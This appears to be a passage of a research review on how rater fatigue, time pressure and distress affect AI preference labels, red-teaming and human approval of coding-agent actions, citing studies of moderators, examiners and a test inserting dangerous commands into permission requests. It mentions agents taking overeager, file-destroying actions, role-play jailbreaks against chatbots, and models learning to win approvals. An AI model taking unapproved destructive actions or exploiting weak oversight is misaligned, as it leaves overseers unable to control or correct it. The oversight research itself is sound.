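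| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

"Accuracy" here mostly means that a majority of other workers accepted the answer. The researchers checked 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%.

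The result is strong evidence that people don't steadily get worse at simple tasks over weeks or months, but much weaker evidence about a single long day. If a person started each evening fresh and finished it exhausted, every part of the timeline would include work done in both states, and the daily pattern would disappear from the averages. These workers could also stop whenever they liked and had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images reached 100 tasks, and those who found the work tiring may have been among those who left.

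Accuracy also did not reflect a small drop in the variety of the writing. The share of word pairs that were unique, a rough measure of variety, fell from 82% to 78% in the image descriptions. That may be harmless in a caption, but it would matter more if the job were to think of new ways to attack an AI system.

Hata and colleagues then tested the effect of pressure to meet a standard by giving 1,134 workers either a strict or a lenient threshold for accepting their work. They told only some of the workers how they were doing. The threshold did not change how well people worked, but those who fell below a strict one tended to quit. So the risk of rejection affected the project mainly by changing who stayed. Raters who depend on one employer can't leave as easily, and the experiment provides little evidence of how they would respond.

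The earlier *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) also found no sign that crowd workers who did more tasks were less accurate. They were very slightly more accurate, though the number of tasks explained less than 3% of the variation in accuracy.

### Examiners on long shifts

Professional examiners are closer to full-time AI raters, because they work set shifts and grade long answers whose quality can vary in many ways. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 people who scored recorded answers to the speaking section of the TOEFL, an English test. They worked under four schedules that differed in how long the day was and how long each session ran without a break. Of the roughly 14,000 recordings, 5,446 had scores fixed in advance, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly.

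Accuracy was high overall, but people with shorter shifts or sessions were more accurate, more consistent and more productive on average. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours in three two-hour sessions. Of the grader studies here, this one bears most directly on rater fatigue, because it compared working hours and measured accuracy against known answers. It seems to conflict with the finding that Swedish nurses' ratings did not shift after six hours at work. Both findings can be right, because random mistakes could lower the examiners' accuracy without biasing their scores in one direction.

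Other studies of examiners do find that scores drift over an exam, but not always in the same direction. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, inserted videos of student performances into a practical medical exam. Some examiners saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter. Yet scores across the whole exam showed no such trend. Yeates and colleagues also describe two earlier medical exams, one in which scores rose by 8.8% from the first station to the last and one in which they fell by about 3%.

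University graders seem to become harsher as they work through a set of assignments. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) found in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* that assignments graded later got lower scores and less polite comments. Canvas, the grading software, sorts students by surname, which puts those at the end of the alphabet at a disadvantage. When graders worked from Z to A, the disadvantage moved to students at the beginning. Students graded later also asked for more regrades, which Pei and colleagues take as a sign of poorer grading. But lower marks would lead to more regrade requests even if the marks were correct.

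*The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020) found the opposite pattern in a study of four English teachers. Each teacher graded the same 28 essays in a three-hour session, with two of the teachers working in reverse order. The last essays graded got the highest scores and the fewest comments. The paper also discusses an earlier study in which three essay graders reported being tired over four hours, but their scores showed no effect.

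None of the studies that found a lean shows that fatigue caused it. Examiners may recalibrate as they learn what a typical answer looks like, or lose patience with seeing the same mistake. If fatigue was responsible, the direction of the lean seems to depend on the task, so the direction found in one labeling project would be a poor guide to another.

Growing stricter or more lenient also affects preference labels less than it affects exam grades. A rater who becomes half a point harsher on everything takes half a point off both responses, so the comparison between them stays the same. The change would matter more where raters score one response at a time, as in PRISM, or decide whether a response is acceptable. A tired rater would distort a comparison only by becoming harsher about some things than others, for instance by losing patience with long answers.

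### Timers, pay and job security

The best evidence on whether raters ever work under conditions that could put them in such a state comes from the raters themselves. Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the output of Google's AI products, for the *Guardian* investigation *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*.

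One rater said that about six months into the job, the timer for each task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. If a task has two such responses, reading them once takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. The shorter timer would then cut the time left for checking and deciding from 26 minutes to 11. Raters who skip some of the checking to keep up would tend to let through confident false statements, and many of them could make this same error.

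Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Managers soon complained that she was too slow, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". A third, Rachael Sawyer, said that having to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, had given her anxiety and panic attacks. General raters started at 16 US dollars an hour and those with more specialized skills at 21. The specialist team had grown to almost 2,000 people, but after repeated layoffs in 2025 about 1,500 raters remained across both groups, according to several workers.

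Some practices the workers described would hide the effects of pressure. When two raters disagreed, they had to meet and reach a consensus, and one worker said that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. Agreement in the data would then look high, as it may have among the Setswana annotators who worked at the same time. Since December 2024, Google has told contractors working on its Gemini models not to skip prompts outside their expertise, but to rate the parts they understand and add a note. A poor label on an astrophysics question could therefore result from a lack of expertise, time pressure or both.

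These accounts come from ten people who agreed to speak to a journalist, so they can't show how common such conditions are. They support the first premise, that evaluators' states vary in real work, at least for some raters at one large contractor. Their relevance to trained models is less clear. Google told Bansal that the ratings are among many data points that help it measure how well its systems work, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the ratings aren't used as preference labels to train a reward model, but they could still affect models indirectly, because a company that measures its systems with hurried ratings may release the wrong version or overlook a fault.

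Google has organized other rating work differently. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes six in-house annotators at Google Research who compared AI-written summaries. Google paid them by the day, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, to encourage careful work. So rating work can be done without the timers used at GlobalLogic, although a daily rate is easier to afford for six trained people than for thousands.

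Even this team may have felt some pressure. The researchers gave the annotators a new screen that let them highlight matching words in an article and its summaries. All six said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators may have felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs, though unfamiliarity could also explain why some hardly used it. Annotators who feel such pressure may also hesitate to tell an employer that they are too tired to judge well.

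Agreement between the annotators fell from an average of 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The new task was also harder, because annotators had to rank the best summaries rather than just pick a single winner. An analyst who saw only the drop might have blamed fatigue.

### The study that is still missing

No public study appears to have measured or manipulated raters' fatigue, hurry or stress and tracked the effect on AI preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such an effect either. They suspect that strained raters prefer validating replies, and they predict that this preference will grow with exposure to distressing content. Testing the prediction requires records of individual raters that only the companies have.

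Several studies partly address how working conditions affect preference labels. Ling and colleagues varied working hours, but they measured accuracy on spoken English rather than preferences. Gooding and colleagues collected real preferences between AI outputs, but they varied the screen and the task, not the annotators' hours or deadlines. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing annotators by their mood and fatigue. Its tests, on standard datasets such as handwritten digits, assume that fatigue worsens performance by 2% or 4%. They can therefore show what a scheduling system would do if fatigue had that effect on people, but they provide no evidence that it does.

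A contractor that has already halved its raters' time limits could study the effect using labels it already has. If the same raters compared similar responses before and after the change, their labels would show whether the shorter limit changed their choices, and in which direction. A stronger test would give both time limits to the same raters in random order and train a separate reward model on the labels from each limit.

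## Red-teaming and repeated exposure to disturbing material

Preference raters usually judge answers to requests that other people wrote. Red-teamers also write the requests, often while playing someone they would despise. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor" because the worker helps create the disturbing material as well as viewing it. To find out whether a chatbot will produce racist propaganda, a red-teamer may have to learn the coded language of white supremacists and write to the chatbot as one of them.

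Strain could distort the results in several ways. Worn-out red-teamers may try fewer attacks, or keep using one that has already worked. Long exposure to violent or hateful answers may numb people, so they rate later answers as less severe, or make them more easily alarmed, so they rate later answers as more severe. The people most upset by the work may also quit, which can change the average rating even if everyone who stays judges as before.

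### Distress among red-teamers

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured red-teamers' distress before and after a session. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that often faces prejudice, and asked them to make chatbots express that prejudice. One participant told a chatbot to play a senior manager about to meet a new employee from such a university. In 45 minutes, the group made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful.

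Average distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, and negative mood rose by about as much. Five people reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. But nobody did a harmless chatbot task for comparison, so some of the increase may have come from doing hard, unfamiliar work. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had larger increases in negative mood.

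The distress did not visibly slow them down. Most improved after their first success, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. But their attacks were less varied than the total suggests. In 37 of the 82 attempts, they told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, and they often reused a successful prompt with a new role or setting. The repetition may have been efficient, especially since the researchers had supplied role-play as one of several optional templates. The study doesn't link the repetition to distress, and a 45-minute session is too short to show what happens late in a shift.

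In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 professional content workers, nine of them red-teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red-teamers. Some described intrusive thoughts, constant watchfulness and moral injury, which is guilt or shame from taking part in something that violates one's beliefs. Success could make this worse for red-teamers, because it meant they had made the model produce something harmful. Across the whole survey, however, people rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on disturbing content, while most of the people surveyed spent 30 to 40.

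There is little other direct evidence, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out. Pendse and colleagues rely mainly on parallels with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They also cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though to a lesser degree when she communicated only by text. This evidence makes it plausible that playing a hostile role toward a chatbot is stressful, but it can't show how many red-teamers become ill. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that participants in an early Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), felt positive about their tasks. Anthropic paid them for their time instead of setting quotas, to avoid adding to their stress.

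### The larger studies of moderators

Researchers know more about content moderators, who decide whether posts break an online platform's rules. For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues gave questionnaires on depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to two groups of moderators and to a comparison group of data labelers and technical support workers. The table shows the share of each group that scored above the usual clinical cutoff.

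| Group | PTSD | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| 166 moderators, recruited through international contractors | 25.9% | 48.5% |
| 19 moderators in the United States | 26.3% | 42.1% |
| 26 US data labelers and support workers | 15.4% | 30.8% |

The US moderators were not reliably more likely than the comparison group to exceed either cutoff. Clinical interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19 moderators, far fewer than the questionnaire suggested, and a current mood disorder in three. They diagnosed neither condition in anyone in the comparison group.

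Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. They found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 34.6% in an earlier anonymous survey. People who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and daily hours of exposure, perhaps because most of their moderators spent four hours a day or less on such material. Neither team tested people before they took the job, so some of the distress may have been there already.

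### Severity ratings and the people who leave

These studies show that many moderators are distressed, but not that distressed moderators make different decisions. The evidence that they do is a few personal impressions. One of Zhang's interviewees said that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgment, and another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. If both descriptions are accurate, ratings could move in either direction, even in the same person. Kim, Zhang, Gauthier, Spence and their colleagues did not compare anyone's ratings of the same material before and after long exposure.

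Severity ratings can also fall for reasons other than numbing. An insult may seem mild to someone who has just spent an hour reading torture scenes. The rating rules may also change. In Bansal's *Guardian* investigation, Rachael Sawyer described being moved without warning from occasional to full-time review of violent and sexual content. She also said that answers her team would have rejected in 2024 became acceptable in 2025. New guidelines that April no longer treated an AI's repetition of a user's slur as a safety violation. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed. An analyst who saw only the ratings might have concluded that Sawyer and her colleagues had become numb.

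Raters quitting can produce the same pattern. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of ways to soften hateful text for moderators, notes that accumulated strain can lead moderators to quit. Suppose ten people rate the severity of the same answer from 0 to 10. Four who find it very upsetting give it 8, and the other six give it 5, for an average of 6.2. If three of the four then quit, the average drops to 5.4 although nobody has changed their mind. An analyst who compared only the seven who stayed would find no change, because their average was 5.4 from the start.

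The people who leave may be the ones who best recognize a particular harm. Kim and colleagues cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Precautions can also remove such people. Kim's team turned away seven applicants with symptoms of trauma, and Anthropic let reviewers preview a transcript and skip it. Both measures protect people, but they also leave the ratings to those who can better tolerate the material.

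Studies of wellbeing have the same weakness. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months while they used a psychological support program. Their trauma symptoms from viewing other people's suffering did not rise significantly. But only some participants provided data at all three points, and anyone who had quit because of the work would probably be missing.

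### Blurred and gray images

Blurring disturbing images might protect the people who review them, but it could also make the images harder to judge. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had crowd workers sort images into categories such as sexual, violent or safe. A medium blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. When workers could reveal parts of a strongly blurred image by clicking on them or moving the mouse over them, accuracy stayed within two points of the level for unblurred images. Das and colleagues report that adjustable blurring also reduced the emotional impact. But each worker judged only nine images, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts through a working week.

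An earlier study at Google followed real moderators for two weeks with normal images and two weeks with altered ones. Grayscale images raised the moderators' positive mood, while blurred ones lowered it and frustrated them. Neither change affected negative mood.

The largest experiments found no benefit from graying or blurring images. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to judge normal, gray or blurred images. In a second experiment, 365 people could choose the format, and they rarely chose gray or blurred. Neither alteration reduced anxiety, negative mood or intrusive memories. The researchers suggest that people may have imagined the missing details. They had picked images that remained recognizable when blurred, and in the first experiment they excluded 55 people who had misjudged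 harmless images or clear violations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether blurring causes mistakes.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) found that blurring reduced negative feelings by 26% but made images much harder to interpret. Its participants reported how they felt while looking at an image, whereas Lewitzka and Takarangi measured mood and memories afterward, so blurring may ease distress in the moment without preventing it later.

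Many red-teamers work mainly with text, which is harder to hide from someone who has to judge it. *HateBuffer* proposes altering hateful wording, but a red-teamer may need the exact words to decide whether an answer breaks the rules.

### Five faults in the fourth hour

Suppose a red team finds 20 faults in its first hour, then 13, 8 and finally 5. The system may be running out of faults, or the team may be running out of energy. Both explanations fit the same record:

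| | Few faults left | Tired team |
|---|---|---|
| Faults at the start | 54 | 1,000 |
| Share of remaining faults an alert team finds per hour | 37% | 2% |
| Found by the original team in hour four | 5 | 5 |
| Expected from a fresh team in hour four | 5 | 19 |
| Faults left after the original team's four hours | 8 | 954 |

A fresh team can distinguish between the two. Before the test, the developer draws lots to decide who starts in the first hour and who rests until the fourth. Without random assignment, the more skilled people might end up on one team. The fresh team needs a list of the faults already found, so that it counts only new ones. It also needs practice on another system, since Kim's participants struggled until their first success. If the fresh team finds about 5 faults, the system is probably running out of faults that these methods can find. If it finds 19, many remain. A result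 of 9 could easily be due to chance, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison.

Even a result of 19 wouldn't prove that the first team was tired, because new people also bring new ideas. The developer could ask the first team to try again after a night's sleep, but a break can also bring new ideas. Either way, the low count in the fourth hour would have been a poor reason to stop testing.

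The same uncertainty makes "no further faults found" weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one dangerous fault remains. If an alert team has an 80% chance of finding it in an hour, an hour without finding it lowers the probability to 17%. If a tired team has only a 20% chance, the probability falls only to 44%. A developer who hasn't checked how well the team is working can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

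### What automation leaves to people

In automated red-teaming, an AI model writes the attacks, and often another judges the answers. Neither gets tired or distressed, and the developer can run the same attacks on each new version of a system. An automated attacker can still stop producing new kinds of attack, so its failure to find more faults doesn't show that none remain. Trying a different attacker, human or automated, serves the same purpose as bringing in a fresh team.

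Prepared lists of prompts are a simpler form of automation. One of Zhang's interviewees found it reassuring to run prompts that someone else had written. Using a list relieves some of the guilt of inventing attacks, but it limits the search to faults its writers thought of.

People still have to decide which harms to look for and whether the automated judgments are right. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) presents an automated test for AI therapists and reports how nine professionals reacted. One red-teamer doubted that conversations between two AIs could replace real red-teaming, but was persuaded after learning that mental health professionals had approved much of the material. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) lists scenario libraries and calibration methods among the tools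 that could help people and automated systems work together.

Automation may spare people from playing hostile roles but increase the number of disturbing answers they read. An automated attacker can produce thousands of harmful answers, and if software passes only the worst or most ambiguous ones to people, they will see fewer harmless answers in between. Their work would then be closer to content moderation than to the red-teaming that Pendse and colleagues describe.

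## Approving and monitoring AI actions

The user of a coding agent gets a stream of small requests, such as to install a package, run a test or delete a folder. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving these requests without examining them. Despite the name, people who aren't tired may do it too.

### Four reasons to approve a bad command

Someone who lets an agent delete the wrong folder may have clicked automatically, after hundreds of harmless requests. They may have been mentally tired after a long day. They may have read the command carefully and not understood it. Or they may have made a reasonable bet that this request, like nearly all the others, was harmless. Each reason predicts a different response to a change in the work:

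| Reason for approving | Should help the user catch more | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A prompt that looks unfamiliar or needs a different response | A night's sleep |
| Mental fatigue | A break or a night's sleep | A new look for the prompt |
| Lack of expertise | An explanation of what the command will do | A break |
| A reasonable bet | Higher stakes, or news that dangerous requests have become common | A new look for the prompt |

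An experimenter could test these predictions by trying each change on a randomly chosen group and slipping the same dangerous request into everyone's work. The reasons can combine, since fatigue makes checking harder and so makes it more tempting to approve a request without checking it.

Whether it is sensible to approve requests without checking them depends on how often they are dangerous and how much harm they could do. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a proper check takes 30 seconds, and checking catches 80% of the dangerous requests. A user will then spend more than ten hours checking for each dangerous request caught. That is a waste of time if the worst outcome is an hour spent restoring files, but worthwhile if the agent could erase a company's customer records.

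Expertise doesn't help if the approval prompt leaves out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of them the same reports, the approval prompt gave users too little information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

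*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. Reading a customer list and uploading a file may each be acceptable alone, but not together if the file contains the list. Even a rested expert who saw only the upload request would probably approve it.

### What users approve and what they reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people click reflexively. The plan rejections show that users as a group are willing to refuse, but they don't show that users are careless about commands. A plan is a readable description of work, and users may reject one just to ask for changes. Most commands are probably safe, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all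 of them.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users may skip the checks because they are annoyed or because they have weighed the risk, and both differ from failing to read a request.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every request and started watching for signs of trouble. The data don't show whether they catch as many problems this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that developers must judge both what a command will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. It adds that earlier research had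 not examined how they decide on individual requests.

### One dangerous command in each session

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous requests people catch unless someone knows which requests were dangerous. For its August 2026 article on Claude Code, Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated check.

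| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Together they would have blocked 943, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a human second check adds less than the separate catch rates suggest.

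Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which contrasts a reviewer who reads each of five daily requests with one who gets 500 and is clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth.

But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. If they had kept blocking dangerous commands at their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 and still missed 874. The decline over the session therefore accounts for only about 4% of all misses.

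The setting may partly explain why the testers approved dangerous actions. They knew the project wasn't their own, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been destroyed, and approving was less risky for them than it would be on an employer's live database. The experiment probably underestimates how many dangers people catch in their own work, though nobody knows by how much.

The decline is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how long people worked or when the command appeared. People who click without reading may get through more requests, which would make them a larger share of the late group. For example, if careful testers block 34% of dangerous commands and careless ones block none, an early group that is half careful would block 17%. If only 15%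 of the testers who reach 50 requests are careful, that group would block about 5%, even though nobody has become less careful.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help to separate a stricter criterion from lower sensitivity. If they refused 3% of harmless commands at first, as ordinary users do, their early catch rate implies a d′ of about 0.9. A stricter criterion alone would explain the later catch rate of 5% if they then refused only 0.5% of harmless commands. If they still refused 3%, d′ would have dropped to about 0.2.

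Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't ensure safety. But he notes that the automated check missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation that it can resist malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

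Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Employees had refused some of those actions, so people do sometimes catch dangers in real work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the auto mode figure would be lower even if serious harm were equally common in both modes. Users also chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

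### Rare dangers

By the fiftieth request, a tester had seen a long run of harmless commands and had good reason to expect another. That expectation could lower the catch rate even if the tester wasn't tired. People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with visual searches like those of airport baggage screeners.

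Making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which experts missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The English mammogram readers discussed earlier kept up their detection rate through long sessions, but the rarity of cancer may have lowered that rate throughout.

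People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players would also have had less practice recognizing the rarest items.

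A stricter criterion could produce this pattern, and choosing one can be rational. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 might want to make as few errors as possible and count a missed danger as no worse than a mistaken refusal. That reviewer's best criterion is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ above neutral, where p is the share of requests that are dangerous.

| Dangerous requests | Best criterion above neutral | Dangers caught | Sound requests refused |
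|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is as alert and skilled as the one in the top row but misses nine dangers in ten. If a missed danger were 99 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the best criterion when 1% of actions are dangerous would be neutral again, and the reviewer should catch 84% of them. A low catch rate may therefore mean that a reviewer gives too little weight to the harm.

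Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity barely changed, with a difference of 0.13 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because the smaller studies had more extreme results, a possible sign of publication bias.

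The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told that nothing was there. Someone who approves an agent's commands gets a crude version of this feedback when they click and nothing bad seems to happen. That feedback can be wrong, because a command that leaks a password may cause no visible damage for months.

Mind wandering may explain many of the misses that occur when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering,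 the rarity of the target added little to their predictions of misses.

However, those reports may not measure attention accurately. The group with rare targets clearly reported more mind wandering only on displays that contained a T, and participants couldn't know in advance which displays those were. Finding the T may have made people more likely to say they had been concentrating. Dewis and colleagues think that rarity also has some direct effect.

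Explaining the harm of a missed danger could help reviewers whose criterion for flagging an action has become too strict, but it would do less for those who aren't paying attention. Experience alone doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

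### Doctors with a failing AI

Some overseers decide whether to accept an AI's answer rather than whether to let it act. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Complacency is a related problem, in which people check a system less because it has worked well so far.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied both with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in tests. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of each heart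 sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign of a malfunction.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said so.

Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help them resist bad advice, but in the last block these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so they agreed with it in 48% of cases. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, so they must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. This steady accuracy also makes fatigue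 an unlikely cause in this group, although working through 40 recordings with an optional break halfway is a mild test of endurance.

The gap between 52% and 65% is uncertain. The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval from about 2 points in favor of answering first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore good evidence that answering first brought no large benefit in the last block, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

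In Swaroop's experiments with alien patients, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice did follow bad advice less often. They could check the AI's answer against written rules, whereas a heart sound can leave even a doctor unsure. In the trial by Schlicker and colleagues, participants also lost confidence in their first answers over time, though their accuracy held steady. The researchers suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Forming an opinion first may help only when people have some way to check which answer is right.

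The trial has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and the AI became completely wrong just as the pictures stopped matching the sounds, so the researchers can't say which change did more to lower accuracy in the last block. Participants heard recordings without a patient in front of them or any other test results. A real system might fail more gradually, which could be harder to notice.

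### The argument that oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these failures get worse as people do more oversight, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow fast-moving technical detail and approve actions all at once, so they start approving out of habit. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at the skills they need to spot its mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony in automated industry, where operators had to take over in the hardest situations after losing practice in the ordinary ones.

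Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of success, a tired user's approval of a confident summary will teach the system to write more confident summaries. These are easier to approve without thinking, which could further weaken oversight.

Anthropic's figures suggest that approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all requests. These rates imply that an approval raises the odds that a command is safe by a factor of only about 1.12, though this estimate is rough because the two groups worked under different conditions. If approvals depend so little on danger, a system trained to get them could learn mainly what makes people comfortable approving.

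One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues discuss is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while people using an agent have to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The usage data on experienced Claude Code users give the objection some support, though, since those users approve more automatically but also interrupt more. That looks more like a new way of supervising than a simple loss of interest.

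Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that users rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. A better interface also doesn't shorten a reviewer's shift. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody has shown that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that training on human preferences can't fix the problem if the people supplying those preferences have stopped looking carefully.

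The short-term part of their argument has better support than the long-term part. The Claude Code experiment is consistent with attention fading within a session, and in the heart-sound trial people deferred to a failing system. Neither study followed people for months to see whether overseeing AI made them worse at it. Much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from people's own reports and from research on other uses of AI, such as writing essays. A stronger test would randomly assign some reviewers to regular unaided work and compare how well they and the other reviewers catch errors a year later.

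### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14, the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems, does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary coding agents will mostly fall outside these categories, so the Claude Code experiment is relevant here only as evidence about people.

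According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to:

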